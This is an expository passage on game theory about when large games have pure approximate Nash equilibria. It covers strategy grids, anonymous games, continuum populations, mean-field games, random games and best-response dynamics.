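Many choices, such as a price, a departure time or a place to sit, come from a continuous range. The theorem does not directly cover infinitely many strategies, because log(2mn) is then infinite. But if a player's payoff changes only gradually with her own strategy, a finite grid of strategies can approximate the whole range.

Suppose each player chooses a number between 0 and 1, and moving her own choice by a distance t changes her payoff by at most ct. Cut the interval into M equal pieces and allow only their midpoints. Every number is then within 1/2M of an allowed one. The restricted game is finite, so if δ is small enough, the theorem gives it a pure ε′-equilibrium. Now let the players choose any number again. A player who is tempted by some number x could instead have moved to the nearest midpoint, which would have earned her at most c/2M less.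 Moving to that midpoint gains her at most ε′, so moving to x gains her at most ε′ + c/2M. The same profile is therefore a pure equilibrium of the full game with tolerance

ε = ε′ + c/2M.

The argument doesn't use Nash's theorem for the infinite game. It also doesn't require a player's payoff to vary smoothly with the other players' choices, because δ already limits the effect of those choices.

For example, suppose 10,001 people each choose a spot on a beach one kilometre long. Each likes some of the others and wants to avoid the rest. Her payoff is the average of her scores with everyone else. Her score with a person she likes is 1 minus the distance between them in kilometres, and her score with a person she wants to avoid is the distance itself. If there are only two people, and one likes the other but the other wants to avoid her, at least one of them has a regret of at least 1/4 wherever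 they stand. With 10,001 people, one person's move changes another's payoff by at most 1/10,000, so δ = 0.0001. A person who moves a distance t changes her own payoff by at most t, so c = 1.

| Spots in the grid | ε′ from the theorem | Rounding loss | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.05 | 0.149 |
| 100 | 0.108 | 0.005 | 0.113 |
| 1,000 | 0.116 | 0.0005 | 0.116 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.138 | 0.0000005 | 0.138 |

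A coarse grid loses too much in rounding, while a very fine one adds more strategies than necessary. The best choice is around 150 spots, which gives a total just under 0.113. So whoever likes or avoids whom, everyone can be placed on the beach so that nobody could gain more by moving than she would from being 113 metres closer to everyone she likes and 113 metres further from everyone she avoids. If each person had two fixed strategies instead of a whole kilometre of beach, the theorem would give 0.092.

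Replacing an infinite set with a finite one is an old technique. Pradelski and Tarbush trace the use of restricted strategy sets to approximate equilibria back to Fudenberg and Levine in 1986. *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions* (2026) applies a similar approximation to games that move between states over time. In that setting, an equilibrium of a fine enough finite version is an ε-equilibrium of the original game on any bounded region of states.

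The guarantee's ε′ grows with the number of quantities a strategy involves. If a strategy consists of d numbers and the grid allows M values for each, the grid has Mᵈ points, so log M in the theorem becomes d log M. With 10,000 players, δ = 1/n, 100 values and 20 numbers per strategy, ε′ rises from 0.108 to about 0.29, not counting any loss from rounding. Deb and Kalai also allow infinite strategy sets in their stability theorem, but according to Gradwohl and Kalai, the sets must have finitely many dimensions.

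Even in one dimension, the argument fails if payoffs jump, as they do in the game with a coin for each opponent. A player can write her k coins as the first k binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so that her strategy is a point on the interval. For k = 4, the numbers 0.0111 and 0.1000 are 1/16 apart but differ in every digit, so moving from one to the other can turn a payoff of 1/4 into −1/4. With k opponents, such neighbours are 1/2ᵏ apart. To keep the rounding loss small, the grid would need a point for nearly every one of the 2ᵏ lists of coins, and with that many strategies the theorem again improves on the easy bound by at most a constant factor.

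## What changes when only the numbers choosing each strategy matter?

When payoffs depend only on how many players choose each strategy, the guarantee no longer weakens as the population grows. Azrieli and Shmaya proved that an anonymous game has a pure ε-equilibrium whenever

δ ≤ ε/2m,

whatever the number of players. In other words, every anonymous game with influence bound δ has a pure 2mδ-equilibrium.

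With 10,000 players, two strategies and δ = 0.01, this gives ε = 0.04, while the general theorem gives 9.2, which is too large to be useful. In a general game, each player may care about a different part of the population, so a proof has to control thousands of unrelated payoffs at once. Everyone's payoff in an anonymous game depends on the same m numbers, so a profile that gets those numbers nearly right works for every player.

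The drawback is that m no longer sits inside a logarithm. For 10,000 players and δ = 0.0001, the two theorems guarantee the following tolerances:

| Strategies per player | ε from the anonymous theorem | ε from the general theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.108 |
| 570 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.124 |

Above about 570 strategies, the general theorem gives the better bound even for an anonymous game.

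### Fractions of people

The proof starts from a mixture, as the proof of the general theorem does. But it counts a player who puts probability 0.3 on a road as three tenths of a person on that road, rather than drawing the player's road at random.

The game gives payoffs only for whole numbers of people, so the proof has to extend them to fractions. Fix a player and one of her strategies, and let F(d) be what she earns from it when the other players' choices add up to the list of counts d. For a fractional list x, let F(x) be the largest value, over all whole-number lists d, of

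F(d) − δ · (the number of people who must move to turn d into x).

If x is a list of whole numbers, the largest value comes from d = x, because moving one person changes her payoff by at most δ. So the formula agrees with the original game. Between whole numbers it varies continuously, and moving a tenth of a person changes it by at most δ/10.

We can extend the game by letting each player split one unit of weight among the strategies in any proportions and earn the average of F over her strategies, weighted by those proportions. Nash's procedure for adjusting profiles still works, because it requires only that payoffs be continuous and that each player's payoff be an average over her own strategies. So the extended game has an equilibrium, in which every strategy a player puts weight on is a best reply to the others' fractional counts.

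The remaining step is to have each person use a single strategy without changing the totals. Suppose Ann and Ben both split themselves between roads 1 and 2. Ann can shift weight from road 1 to road 2 while Ben shifts the same amount back, until one of them has left a road completely. This also works in longer loops. If Ann uses roads 1 and 2, Ben uses 2 and 3, and Cleo uses 3 and 1, then Ann can shift weight from 1 to 2 while Ben shifts the same amount from 2 to 3 and Cleo from 3 to 1, until one of them leaves a road. Nobody starts using a new strategy.

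When no loops remain, at most m − 1 players are still divided, where m is the number of strategies. We can represent each strategy as a dot and have each divided player join the dots of the strategies she uses. If we add these players one at a time, each joins clusters of dots that were separate before, because there are no loops, so the number of clusters falls by at least one. That number starts at m and cannot fall below 1.

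This is a case of the Shapley–Folkman theorem, which concerns sums of sets with gaps in them. With two strategies, each of n players adds either 0 or 1 to the number choosing the second strategy, so the total can be any whole number from 0 to n. A fractional total in that range is at most 1/2 from a whole number, however large n is. With m strategies, the possible totals are lattice points in m − 1 dimensions, and any fractional total can be reached with all but at most m − 1 players each playing a pure strategy.

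The last players now each pick any strategy from their own mixture, which moves at most m − 1 people. Leaving a player out of the counts she faces can add a discrepancy of one more person. Those counts therefore differ from the fractional ones by at most m people, and each of her payoffs differs by at most mδ. Her strategy was a best reply to the fractional counts. The change in counts can raise an alternative's payoff by at most mδ and lower her own strategy's payoff by at most mδ, so her regret is at most 2mδ.

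The same argument also works when there are a few types of player, such as commuters and tourists, and payoffs depend on how many of each type choose each strategy. With T types, the rounding leaves at most m − 1 divided players of each type, and the tolerance becomes 2(T(m − 1) + 1)δ. In Kalai's version of matching pennies with 5,000 men and 5,000 women, where δ is 1/5,000, this gives ε = 0.0012.

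### How much room is left

Salim Rashid proved the first result of this kind, for the limit of many players, in *Equilibrium points of non-atomic games* (1983). Daskalakis and Papadimitriou gave an explicit bound in *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2007). They smooth the function that maps each list of counts to the counts of best replies so that Brouwer's theorem applies, and use Hall's marriage theorem, a result about matching people to places, to choose which players to move. Their tolerance grows with m². For two strategies, their argument gives 30δ, while Azrieli and Shmaya's gives 4δ. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou conjectured that a bound proportional to m was possible, and the 2mδ theorem confirmed it.

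The tolerance cannot fall below δ. Suppose an even number n of people choose between two cafés. Half are conformists, who earn the share of other people who choose the same café, and half are contrarians, who earn the share who choose the other one. One person's influence is 1/(n − 1). This game, simplified from one in Carmona and Podczeck's *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games* (2021), has no exact pure equilibrium for any even n.

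The number of other people is odd, so each person sees a majority at one of the two cafés. In an exact pure equilibrium, two conformists can't be at different cafés. Each would need to see a majority at her own, but each sees the other at the rival café and everyone else looks the same to both. All conformists must therefore choose the same café. Every contrarian then sees a majority there and goes to the other one. Each conformist now sees n/2 contrarians at the other café and only n/2 − 1 conformists at her own, so she wants to move. Her regret is 1/(n − 1), which is exactly δ, and no pure profile does better.

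How the tolerance must grow with the number of strategies, m, is less clear. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou point out that any game can be made anonymous by adding enough strategies. Each player announces a name along with her choice and gets a very low payoff if the name isn't her own, so who chose what can be read from the counts.

We can apply this to the lights game, in which n players each control one switch. Attaching names gives every player 2n strategies. One player's influence is still at most 60/√n, and for large n the game still has no pure 1/3-equilibrium. We can also add a blank strategy and any number of bystanders who only want to choose it. The population then grows while the number of strategies, m, stays at 2n + 1, so the tolerance in anonymous games must grow at least in proportion to √m · δ. The theorem's bound grows in proportion to m · δ, and these arguments don't close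 the gap between the two.

Anonymity without small influence does not guarantee a pure approximate equilibrium. Suppose 10,000 people each show heads or tails. Half of them win if the number of heads is even, and the other half win if it is odd. In every pure profile, each loser could win by turning over her own coin. The influence bound is 1, and the largest regret in every pure profile is also 1.

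Small random errors change this. If each person has a 1% chance of showing a random side instead of the one she intended, the result is practically a fair coin toss whatever people intend, and nobody gains by changing her mind. *The Lipschitz Constant of Perturbed Anonymous Games* (2020) proves more generally that every anonymous game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player uses one definite strategy apart from a small chance of error. The chance of error and the tolerance both shrink at least as fast as m/n^(1/3). The errors lower the influence bound, and the tolerance is the chance of error plus 2m times the lowered bound.

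### The restaurant

The theorem for anonymous games allows far more influence than the general one, and self-purification can fail at those levels of influence. Azrieli and Shmaya show this with the example of a town that has one restaurant, which people like to be lively but not crowded.

Suppose the town has 10,001 people. Someone who goes out earns 1 if the number of other diners is within 33.7 of 5,000. Her payoff falls by 0.05 for each unit of distance outside that range, until it reaches 0. Someone who stays home earns a fixed amount, about 0.615, equal to what a diner would earn on average if everyone else tossed a fair coin to decide whether to go out. So everyone tossing a fair coin is an exact mixed equilibrium.

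On a typical evening, 5,000 people, give or take 50, go to the restaurant after the coin flips. About half the time the number is close enough to 5,000 for diners to earn 1, and everyone at home has a regret of nearly 0.39. On more than a quarter of evenings the restaurant is so empty or so crowded that diners earn 0, and each of them has a regret of 0.615. The result is a 1/4-equilibrium on about one evening in nine. In a city of a million and one people, with the range widened in proportion to the coins' fluctuations, that falls to about one evening in eighty.

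Yet the theorem guarantees a pure 0.2-equilibrium, since m = 2 and δ = 0.05, and the game also has exact pure equilibria. If 5,042 people go out, each diner sees 5,041 others and earns about 0.64, slightly more than she would at home. Anyone at home who joined them would earn about 0.59, slightly less than by staying home. Nobody going out is also an exact equilibrium.

The reason is that the theorem starts from an equilibrium of the extended game, not from the coin-tossing equilibrium. If everyone went out with weight 0.5, each person would see exactly 5,000 other diners and earn 1 by going out, so this is not an equilibrium of the extended game. One equilibrium of that game has everyone going out with weight 0.504. Choosing 5,042 specific people to go out works, but having each person go out with probability 0.504 does not, because the number of diners would again stray from its average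 by about 50 and only a few counts are acceptable.

In the general theorem, the proof that a pure approximate equilibrium exists also shows that random draws from a mixed equilibrium can find one. The existence proof here doesn't show this, because its rounding has to coordinate people's choices. Chen and colleagues note that coordinating through communication or central assignment is impractical in large, decentralised settings.

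### A continuum of players

The rounding error comes from at most m − 1 people, whose share of the population shrinks to zero as n grows. In *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, Schmeidler (1973) studied an infinite population, modelled as a continuum such as the points between 0 and 1. He proved that, under a mild continuity condition, an exact pure equilibrium exists when each player has finitely many strategies and her payoff depends on the others only through the share choosing each strategy.

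The proof first finds an equilibrium in mixed strategies. One person's choice cannot alter the shares, so a player who mixes is indifferent between the strategies she uses. If a group of identical players all put a third on one road and two thirds on another, we can instead assign a third of them to the first road and the rest to the second, this time with no remainder. The shares stay the same, so everyone is still choosing a best reply.

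If players all have different payoffs, there may be no identical players to divide among the strategies. A theorem by Robert Aumann covers this case. When each player is negligible, any average that players can reach by mixing strategies can also be reached with each player choosing a single strategy. Schmeidler later suggested the proof that Azrieli and Shmaya use for finite anonymous games, which relies on the Shapley–Folkman theorem in place of Aumann's.

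A pure equilibrium may not exist when payoffs depend on more than the overall share of players choosing each strategy. For example, suppose people stand in a line, with places running continuously from 0 at the front to 1 at the back. Each shows heads or tails and wants to show the side less common among the people ahead of her. Everyone tossing a fair coin is a mixed equilibrium, but no pure equilibrium exists.

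Suppose that at some place in the line, the people ahead lean towards heads. Further forward, there is a nearest place where the people ahead were evenly balanced. Everyone between the two places saw a lean towards heads and so chose tails, which would have produced a lean towards tails, a contradiction. The same argument rules out a lean towards tails. So every stretch of the line, however short, must be exactly half heads. That is impossible for definite choices on an interval, because any assignment that gives groups a well-defined size contains short stretches that are nearly all heads or nearly all tails.

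If the line has 10,000 people, alternating heads and tails is an exact pure equilibrium. The failure comes from modelling the population as an interval.

### When strategies reveal who chose them

The same failure can occur in anonymous games when the strategy set is infinite. Suppose each person in the line chooses a number between −1 and 1 instead of a side of a coin. A person at place t does best by choosing t or −t, and she slightly prefers the sign that is less common among numbers closer to zero. Payoffs vary continuously if people closer to the front count for more in that comparison.

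This game is anonymous, because only the distribution of numbers matters. But each player's place in the line can be read from their number, much as it could from the announced names above. A pure equilibrium again requires an exact balance of signs in every short stretch, which is impossible on the ordinary unit interval.

Theorists have known of such failures for decades, and *The Necessity of Nowhere Equivalence* (He and Sun, 2013) describes the original counterexample as rather involved. The failures depend on payoffs that respond to the whole distribution. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) credits Rath (1992) with a simple proof that pure equilibria exist when only the average choice matters, including an extension to infinite strategy sets in finitely many dimensions.

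The first repair replaced the interval of players with Loeb spaces, which are very rich sets of players from nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics that uses infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. Later work found that every such game has a pure equilibrium exactly when the player space has a property called saturation. The ordinary spaces that economists use don't have this property.

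He, Sun and Sun (2017), in *Modeling infinitely many agents*, proposed a more flexible condition called nowhere equivalence. It compares the ways of dividing up the population with the coarser divisions based on payoffs alone. The condition holds if every group of positive size contains a subgroup that cannot be identified from payoffs alone. He and Sun proved that, for any fixed uncountable strategy set, this condition is necessary and sufficient for every game whose payoffs fit the coarser divisions to have a pure equilibrium.

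For the line, we can meet the condition by putting many players at each place. Each player is a point in a square, with one coordinate t for their place and another, s, that doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Everyone with s below a half picks t, and everyone else picks −t. Every stretch is then exactly balanced, and nobody wants to change.

The second coordinate acts like a coin toss that each player made before the game began. Otsuka (2025), in *Regularity properties of distributions of correspondences without countable generation*, proves that nowhere equivalence holds exactly when the population carries such an extra label, one that varies continuously and is statistically independent of everything that determines payoffs. A pure equilibrium of this kind is therefore closer to Nash's reading of a mixture, as shares of a population, than to a solution that removes the need for mixing.

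Otsuka also extends the existence theorem to games in which payoffs depend on who makes each choice. Each player has a trait, and payoffs depend on the joint distribution of traits and choices. Earlier theorems restricted the set of traits, but Otsuka allows any set on which one can measure the size of groups. The trait can be the player's identity, so the theorem covers games that are not anonymous. It requires that payoffs vary continuously with the joint distribution and that the extra label exists.

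Mixed equilibria can exist without any of this machinery. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) proves that every game, with any number of players and strategies, has a mixed equilibrium if the probabilities in a mixture need only be finitely additive.

An infinite strategy set causes much less trouble when the population is finite. For strategies between 0 and 1, we can reuse the grid of M midpoints with the anonymous theorem. The tolerance is then 2Mδ from the theorem plus the same c/(2M) from rounding, where c limits how fast a player's payoff changes with her own choice. The sum is smallest when M is about ½√(c/δ), which gives a tolerance of about 2√(cδ).

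With c = 1 and δ = 0.0001, that means 50 grid points and a tolerance of 0.02, whereas the general theorem gave 0.113 for the beach. If the people on the beach cared only about how many others stood at each spot, we could place them so that nobody could gain more than 0.02 by moving.

### What a continuum result says about a finite game

Real populations are finite, so the usefulness of a continuum equilibrium depends on how well it carries over to them. Chen and colleagues give an example with two roads where it carries over well. The travel time on the narrow road is twice the share of drivers who use it, and the travel time on the wide road equals the share who use that road. In the continuum equilibrium, a third of drivers take the narrow road and both journeys take 2/3. If each of n real drivers takes the narrow road with probability 1/3, a driver can cut her expected travel time by at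 most 1/(3n).

The general theorem requires players with similar payoffs to behave similarly. Without this condition, an equilibrium of the continuum game can be far from an equilibrium in a finite game. Suppose each player is a number between 0 and 1, and all of them want to choose the less popular of two options. One exact equilibrium of the continuum game has every rational number choose option 1, while each irrational number i mixes, choosing option 1 with probability 1 − i. The rational numbers have total length zero, so the population splits evenly and everyone is indifferent. But in the finite game with players 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, every player is a rational number, so they all choose option 1, and each could gain nearly the maximum by switching. A continuum equilibrium does not constrain the behaviour of a negligible set of players, and a badly chosen finite sample can come entirely from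 that set.

Papers also differ in how they define an approximate equilibrium. Chen and colleagues count a profile as an ε-equilibrium if at most a share ε of the players have a regret above ε. With a million players and ε = 0.01, up to 10,000 players can have regrets of any size. The definition used here allows no such exceptions. Carmona and Podczeck note that several older results on large games allow similar exceptions, though Kalai's does not.

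Convergence in the opposite direction, from finite games to a continuum game, is more reliable. *Equilibrium convergence in large games* (2020) shows that if finite games approach a continuum game with a saturated space of players, and their mixed equilibria converge, the limit is the outcome of a pure equilibrium of the continuum game.

Exact pure equilibria need not carry over from the continuum to finite games, as the conformists and contrarians show. In the continuum version, it is an exact equilibrium for half the people to go to each café, yet no finite version with an even number of people has an exact pure equilibrium. But a small change to the payoffs can restore one. If half of each group gets a bonus of 0.001 for choosing one café and the other half gets the same bonus for choosing the other, a population of 10,000 has an exact pure equilibrium in which everyone follows her bonus.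 The crowd is then so nearly balanced that no one can gain as much as 0.001 by joining or avoiding the majority.

Carmona and Podczeck prove that large finite games with continuous strategies typically have exact pure equilibria. They assume that payoffs are smooth and depend on finitely many summary statistics of the others' choices, such as the average, and that best replies lie away from the edges of the strategy set. The payoffs of any continuum game in their model can be changed slightly so that all sufficiently large finite approximations of the new game have an exact pure equilibrium in which each player has only one best reply. They also show that every equilibrium of a continuum game in the model is the limit of such equilibria in some sequence of finite games, though the payoffs in those games may differ slightly from the original ones.

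They prefer exact equilibria because an approximate one can be a poor prediction. In their example, each of n players picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns the average of all n numbers. If everyone picks 0, a player who switches to 1 gains only 1/n, so the profile is a pure 1/n-equilibrium. But 1 is the best choice for each player whatever the others do, and if everyone picked it they would all earn 1 instead of 0. In a continuum, no single choice affects the average, so no one gains by switching and every profile is an exact equilibrium, including the one where everyone picks 0.

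Engineers and financial mathematicians use the same approximation in mean-field games, in which many similar players make decisions over time while their circumstances change partly at random. Each player responds to the distribution of the population, not to particular rivals. An equilibrium is a strategy that is optimal given a certain distribution and produces that distribution when everyone uses it. It is usually far easier to find than an equilibrium of the n-player game.

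Djete and Touzi (2026) report in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* that Huang, Malhamé and Caines showed that when n players use such a strategy, the gain from deviating is of order 1/√n. Most such bounds are averages, so a few players in unusual circumstances could gain much more. Djete and Touzi prove that under a strong continuity condition the gain is small for every player, wherever she starts. Under the more usual condition, their bound covers every player who starts within a distance of the centre that grows as a power of n. A player's strategy in their model may depend on a private random number, so the bounds limit what she can expect to gain before the draws, not her regret once everyone's choice is known.

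## Do most large games have one anyway?

The guarantees so far require each player to have limited influence on the others, and many games don't meet that condition. To study games without this structure, game theorists draw every payoff at random and calculate how often a pure equilibrium exists. A large random game has an exact pure equilibrium about 63% of the time, and for any fixed ε > 0, it almost always has a pure ε-equilibrium.

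### One exact equilibrium on average

Suppose each of n players has m strategies, and we draw every player's payoff at every profile independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. At any profile, a player's strategy is her best reply with probability 1/m, because her payoff there is equally likely to rank anywhere among her m options. The players' draws are independent, so the profile is a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1/mⁿ. There are mⁿ profiles, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1 for any n and m.

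The actual number of pure equilibria varies from game to game. Two profiles that differ in the strategies of two or more players involve separate payoffs, so whether one is an equilibrium doesn't affect whether the other is. Two profiles that differ in only one player's strategy cannot both be equilibria, because that player strictly prefers one of them. But each profile has only n(m − 1) such neighbours among mⁿ profiles, so the number of equilibria is a count of many rare, almost independent events and approaches a Poisson distribution. When the mean is 1, the chance of having none is 1/e, or about 37%, so about 63% of large games have at least one pure equilibrium.

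With two players and two strategies each, one random game in eight has no pure equilibrium, because its preferences are circular, as in matching pennies. As the number of players grows, the chance that a random game has a pure equilibrium quickly approaches 1 − 1/e. With 20 players and two strategies each, a standard bound on the error of Poisson approximations shows that the chance is within 0.00002 of that limit.

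Goldberg, Goldman and Newman found the same limit in 1968 for two players with many strategies, and Rinott and Scarsini proved it for many players in 2000.

### What a small tolerance adds

Pradelski and Tarbush proved that for every ε above 0, the probability that a random game has a pure ε-equilibrium tends to 1 as the number of players grows. The number of strategies per player must stay below some fixed limit, but the result holds even when each player has only two.

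Suppose payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1, each player has two strategies and ε = 0.1. A player is content with her strategy unless the other one pays at least 0.1 more, which happens with probability 0.9²/2 = 0.405. So she is content with probability 0.595 instead of 0.5, and the expected number of pure 0.1-equilibria is

2ⁿ · 0.595ⁿ = 1.19ⁿ.

The expected number is about 32 with 20 players and about 36 million with 100 players. For ε = 0.01, the base falls to 1.0199, and it takes about 177 players for the expected number to reach 32.

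The first version of the proof, from 2025, relied on near misses, which are profiles where exactly one player would rather switch. A two-strategy game with n players has n near misses on average. The player who would rather switch has regret below 0.1 with probability 0.19, so a 20-player game has on average about four near misses that are pure 0.1-equilibria. For any ε > 0, each near miss has a fixed positive chance of being a pure ε-equilibrium, and the number of near misses keeps growing with n.

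### Why a large average is not enough

A large expected number does not prove that a typical game has a pure ε-equilibrium, because a few games could have nearly all of them. For example, 1,000 players could form 500 pairs, with each pair playing its own random two-by-two game. Each player is still content with probability 0.595, so the expected number of pure 0.1-equilibria is 1.19¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 10⁷⁵. But a pair has none if, at each of its four outcomes, one player can gain more than 0.1 by switching, as in matching pennies. The chance of this is 2 · 0.405⁴, or about 5.4%. The whole game has a pure 0.1-equilibrium only if every pair has one, and the chance of that is about one in a trillion.

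In the pairs game, one unlucky pair rules out every profile. When each player's payoff depends on everyone, whether one profile is an equilibrium is independent of whether another is if they differ in two or more players' strategies, as with exact equilibria. Neighbouring profiles, which differ in only one player's strategy, share that player's comparison. In the uniform example, this makes them slightly less likely to both be equilibria than if they were independent, so the variance of the number of equilibria is no larger than its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, the chance of having no equilibrium is at most 1/1.19ⁿ, or about 3% for 20 players and 1 in 6,000 for 50.

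Pradelski and Tarbush also prove a version for networks, in which a player's payoff depends on her own and her neighbours' choices. The number of neighbours must grow with the logarithm of the population, and small groups of players must not share too many neighbours, which rules out isolated pockets like the pairs. With two strategies, uniform payoffs, a million players and ε = 0.1, each player needs about 27 neighbours. The concentration argument for small-influence games needed about 12,200, but it covers every such game, while the network result allows rare exceptions.

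Rounding payoffs has much the same effect as tolerating small losses. In *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019), Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues showed that when n players each have two strategies and two payoffs tie with probability α, the number of exact pure equilibria concentrates around (1 + α)ⁿ. If 1,000 players have payoffs on a scale of 100 equally likely levels, the expected number is about 21,000. With a million levels, it is about 1.001. Pradelski and Tarbush place the transition between these cases at the point where the number of levels is of the same order as the number of players.

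When each player has more than 1/ε strategies, there is a simpler reason to expect a pure ε-equilibrium. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, any profile that gives everyone at least 1 − ε is a pure ε-equilibrium, since nobody can gain more than ε by switching. For example, take ε = 0.1 and two players with 100 strategies each, with payoffs drawn independently and uniformly at random. Each of the 10,000 profiles gives both players at least 0.9 with probability 0.01, so the chance that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

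### When players' interests conflict

So far players' payoffs have been independent of one another, but Pradelski and Tarbush also let payoffs at the same profile be correlated. For every profile, a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each player, and her payoff is that number plus w times the average of all players' numbers at that profile. A positive w aligns the players' interests and a negative w opposes them. At w = −1 the payoffs at every profile sum to zero.

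If w stays above some positive constant, even exact pure equilibria exist with probability tending to 1. This requires very little common interest, since with 1,000 players, w = 0.1 means a correlation of about 0.0002 between two players' payoffs.

With negative w, the result for ε-equilibria still holds as long as w stays above −2ε by some fixed margin. When most players are content with a profile, their draws tend to be high, and a negative w then lowers everyone's payoff. The average draw there can exceed the usual average by at most ½, so the penalty is at most |w|/2, and a tolerance larger than that offsets it. For ε = 0.1, w must stay above −0.2, which allows up to 36% of the strongest negative correlation that all pairs of players can share.

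In the zero-sum case, w = −1, the probability of a pure ε-equilibrium tends to 0 for any ε below ½ if players have enough strategies. For large n, the payoff from an alternative strategy is roughly uniform between −½ and ½. So a player who earns u is content with one alternative with probability of at most about u + ½ + ε. Because the players' payoffs sum to zero, the product of these probabilities is largest when everyone earns 0, which gives (½ + ε)ⁿ. With m − 1 alternatives each and mⁿ profiles, the expected number of pure ε-equilibria is at most roughly

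(m(½ + ε)^(m − 1))ⁿ.

This shrinks to zero once the quantity in the outer brackets is below 1, which requires at least 4 strategies for ε = 0.1, 9 for ε = 0.25 and 35 for ε = 0.4. When ε is above ½, the earlier condition holds even for zero-sum games, so a pure ε-equilibrium almost always exists. Neither theorem settles the zero-sum case when there are only two strategies and ε is small.

The lights game, whose payoffs also sum to zero before the cut-off, fails for a similar reason.

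### Finding one by best replies

The simplest way to look for a pure equilibrium is to let players take turns switching to their best reply until nobody wants to move. Whether this works depends heavily on the order of turns. Amiet and colleagues proved that with two strategies per player and no ties, if each turn goes to a random player, the process reaches a pure equilibrium with probability tending to 1, provided one exists.

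*Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) proves that when players in a random game take turns best-responding in a fixed order, the probability that they reach a pure equilibrium tends to 0 as the number of players grows. With 50 players and two strategies each, the paper's bound puts that probability below 1 in 13,000.

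The reason resembles the birthday problem. A player who faces the same combination of other people's choices twice gives the same reply both times. In a fixed rotation, everyone after her then repeats their moves too, so the process loops forever. If everyone has two strategies, a player can face 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, and the first repeat typically comes after about √(2ⁿ⁻¹) rounds. Each turn has a chance of about 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of reaching an equilibrium, so the chance of reaching one before the loop closes is about 1/√(2ⁿ⁻¹), up to a factor that grows much more slowly. With a random order, the process can escape a loop when the turn goes to someone whose best reply leads out of it.

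With two players, the order of moves makes no difference, because a player who moves twice in a row changes nothing the second time. If each player has m strategies, Heinrich and colleagues put the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium at about √(π/m) when m is large, or 18% for 100 strategies. Other work they cite shows that if the two players instead switch to any better strategy, not necessarily the best, they reach a pure equilibrium with high probability whenever one exists.

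*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) explains why best replies succeed so often. It calls a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and a sequence of best replies leads from every other profile to every pure equilibrium. Among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected shrinks exponentially with the number of players, as long as strategies are few compared with players. In a connected game, play is certain to reach an equilibrium eventually if, in each period, every player independently switches to her best reply with some fixed probability between 0 and 1 and otherwise stays put. Hart and Mas-Colell had proved that no rule this simple works in every game with a pure equilibrium, but the exceptions are rare.

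Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, found that among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are connected tends to 0 for two players, about 98.7% for three and 99.998% for four as the number of strategies grows.

Ties create more equilibria but also more traps, which are groups of profiles that improving moves never leave. Amiet and colleagues' proof worked only when the probability of a tie was below about 0.68, since traps are then unlikely to exist. *Finding Pure Nash Equilibria in Large Random Games* (Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong, 2024) extends the result to every tie probability strictly between 0 and 1. Traps and equilibria lie close together, but there are so many more equilibria that the process of improving moves reaches one before it reaches a trap. The theorem also covers a process in which randomly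 chosen players switch without looking at their payoffs and stop only at an equilibrium.

That process can take a very long time to reach an equilibrium. Suppose 100 players each win or lose with equal probability at every profile. There are about 1.5¹⁰⁰ pure equilibria, but each profile is an equilibrium with probability only 0.75¹⁰⁰. After a billion blind switches, the chance of having reached one is still below 1 in 3,000. Best replies do better in the 15-player simulations of Collevecchio and colleagues, but neither their theorem nor the results of Johnston and colleagues bound how long they take.

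Approximate equilibria are just as sparse among the profiles. In the uniform example with 100 players, the 36 million pure 0.1-equilibria are about one profile in 3.5 · 10²². Checking every profile takes time roughly proportional to the size of the payoff table. Computer scientists usually count that as efficient, but it is impractical here because the table has 100 · 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

Random games with two players and many strategies have payoff tables of manageable size. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which each of two players has m strategies and every payoff is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its algorithm looks first for a pure equilibrium, then for a mixed one that uses a chosen small number of strategies, and then falls back on a general method that can take exponential time. The average running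 time stays reasonable only if the fallback is exponentially rare.

If p is at least 0.977/√m, the pure search alone achieves this, because some profile almost certainly gives both players 1. With 1,000 strategies, this threshold is about 3%. The pure search also works when p is below about 0.38/m. For nearly all values in between, the algorithm succeeds by looking for mixed equilibria on a cycle of strategies, each of which wins against the one before it. For random two-player games with general payoffs, it has been an open question for 20 years whether any algorithm runs in polynomial time on average.

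### What "most games" is worth

For exact equilibria, "63% of large games" means 63% of all possible patterns of best replies, because every pattern is equally likely when payoffs are drawn independently and without ties. Heinrich and colleagues use "most games" in this sense. For ε-equilibria, the sizes of payoffs matter as well as their order, so the share also depends on the distribution from which the payoffs are drawn.

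Random games are very different from the games covered by the structural theorems. When one player switches actions, every other player's payoff is replaced by an independent draw. If payoffs are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average change is a third, and in a large game the influence bound δ is close to 1. Payoffs also depend on which players chose which actions. Pradelski and Tarbush note that a random game has probability zero of being anonymous or of having small influence, so their theorem and the structural ones do not imply each other.

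A kind of game can also be vanishingly rare among random games but common in practice. Potential games are one example. In a potential game, a single quantity rises whenever any player improves her own payoff, so improving moves can never form a cycle. The road game is a potential game. Johnston and colleagues show that games with no cycles of best replies, which include all potential games, make up at most a fraction e^(−cn2ⁿ) of the games with a pure equilibrium, for some positive constant c.

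The deeper difficulty is that nobody could write down a typical large game, because one with 1,000 players and two strategies each consists of about 10³⁰⁴ unrelated payoffs. People can describe the games they actually play in far less space, so those games are not typical.

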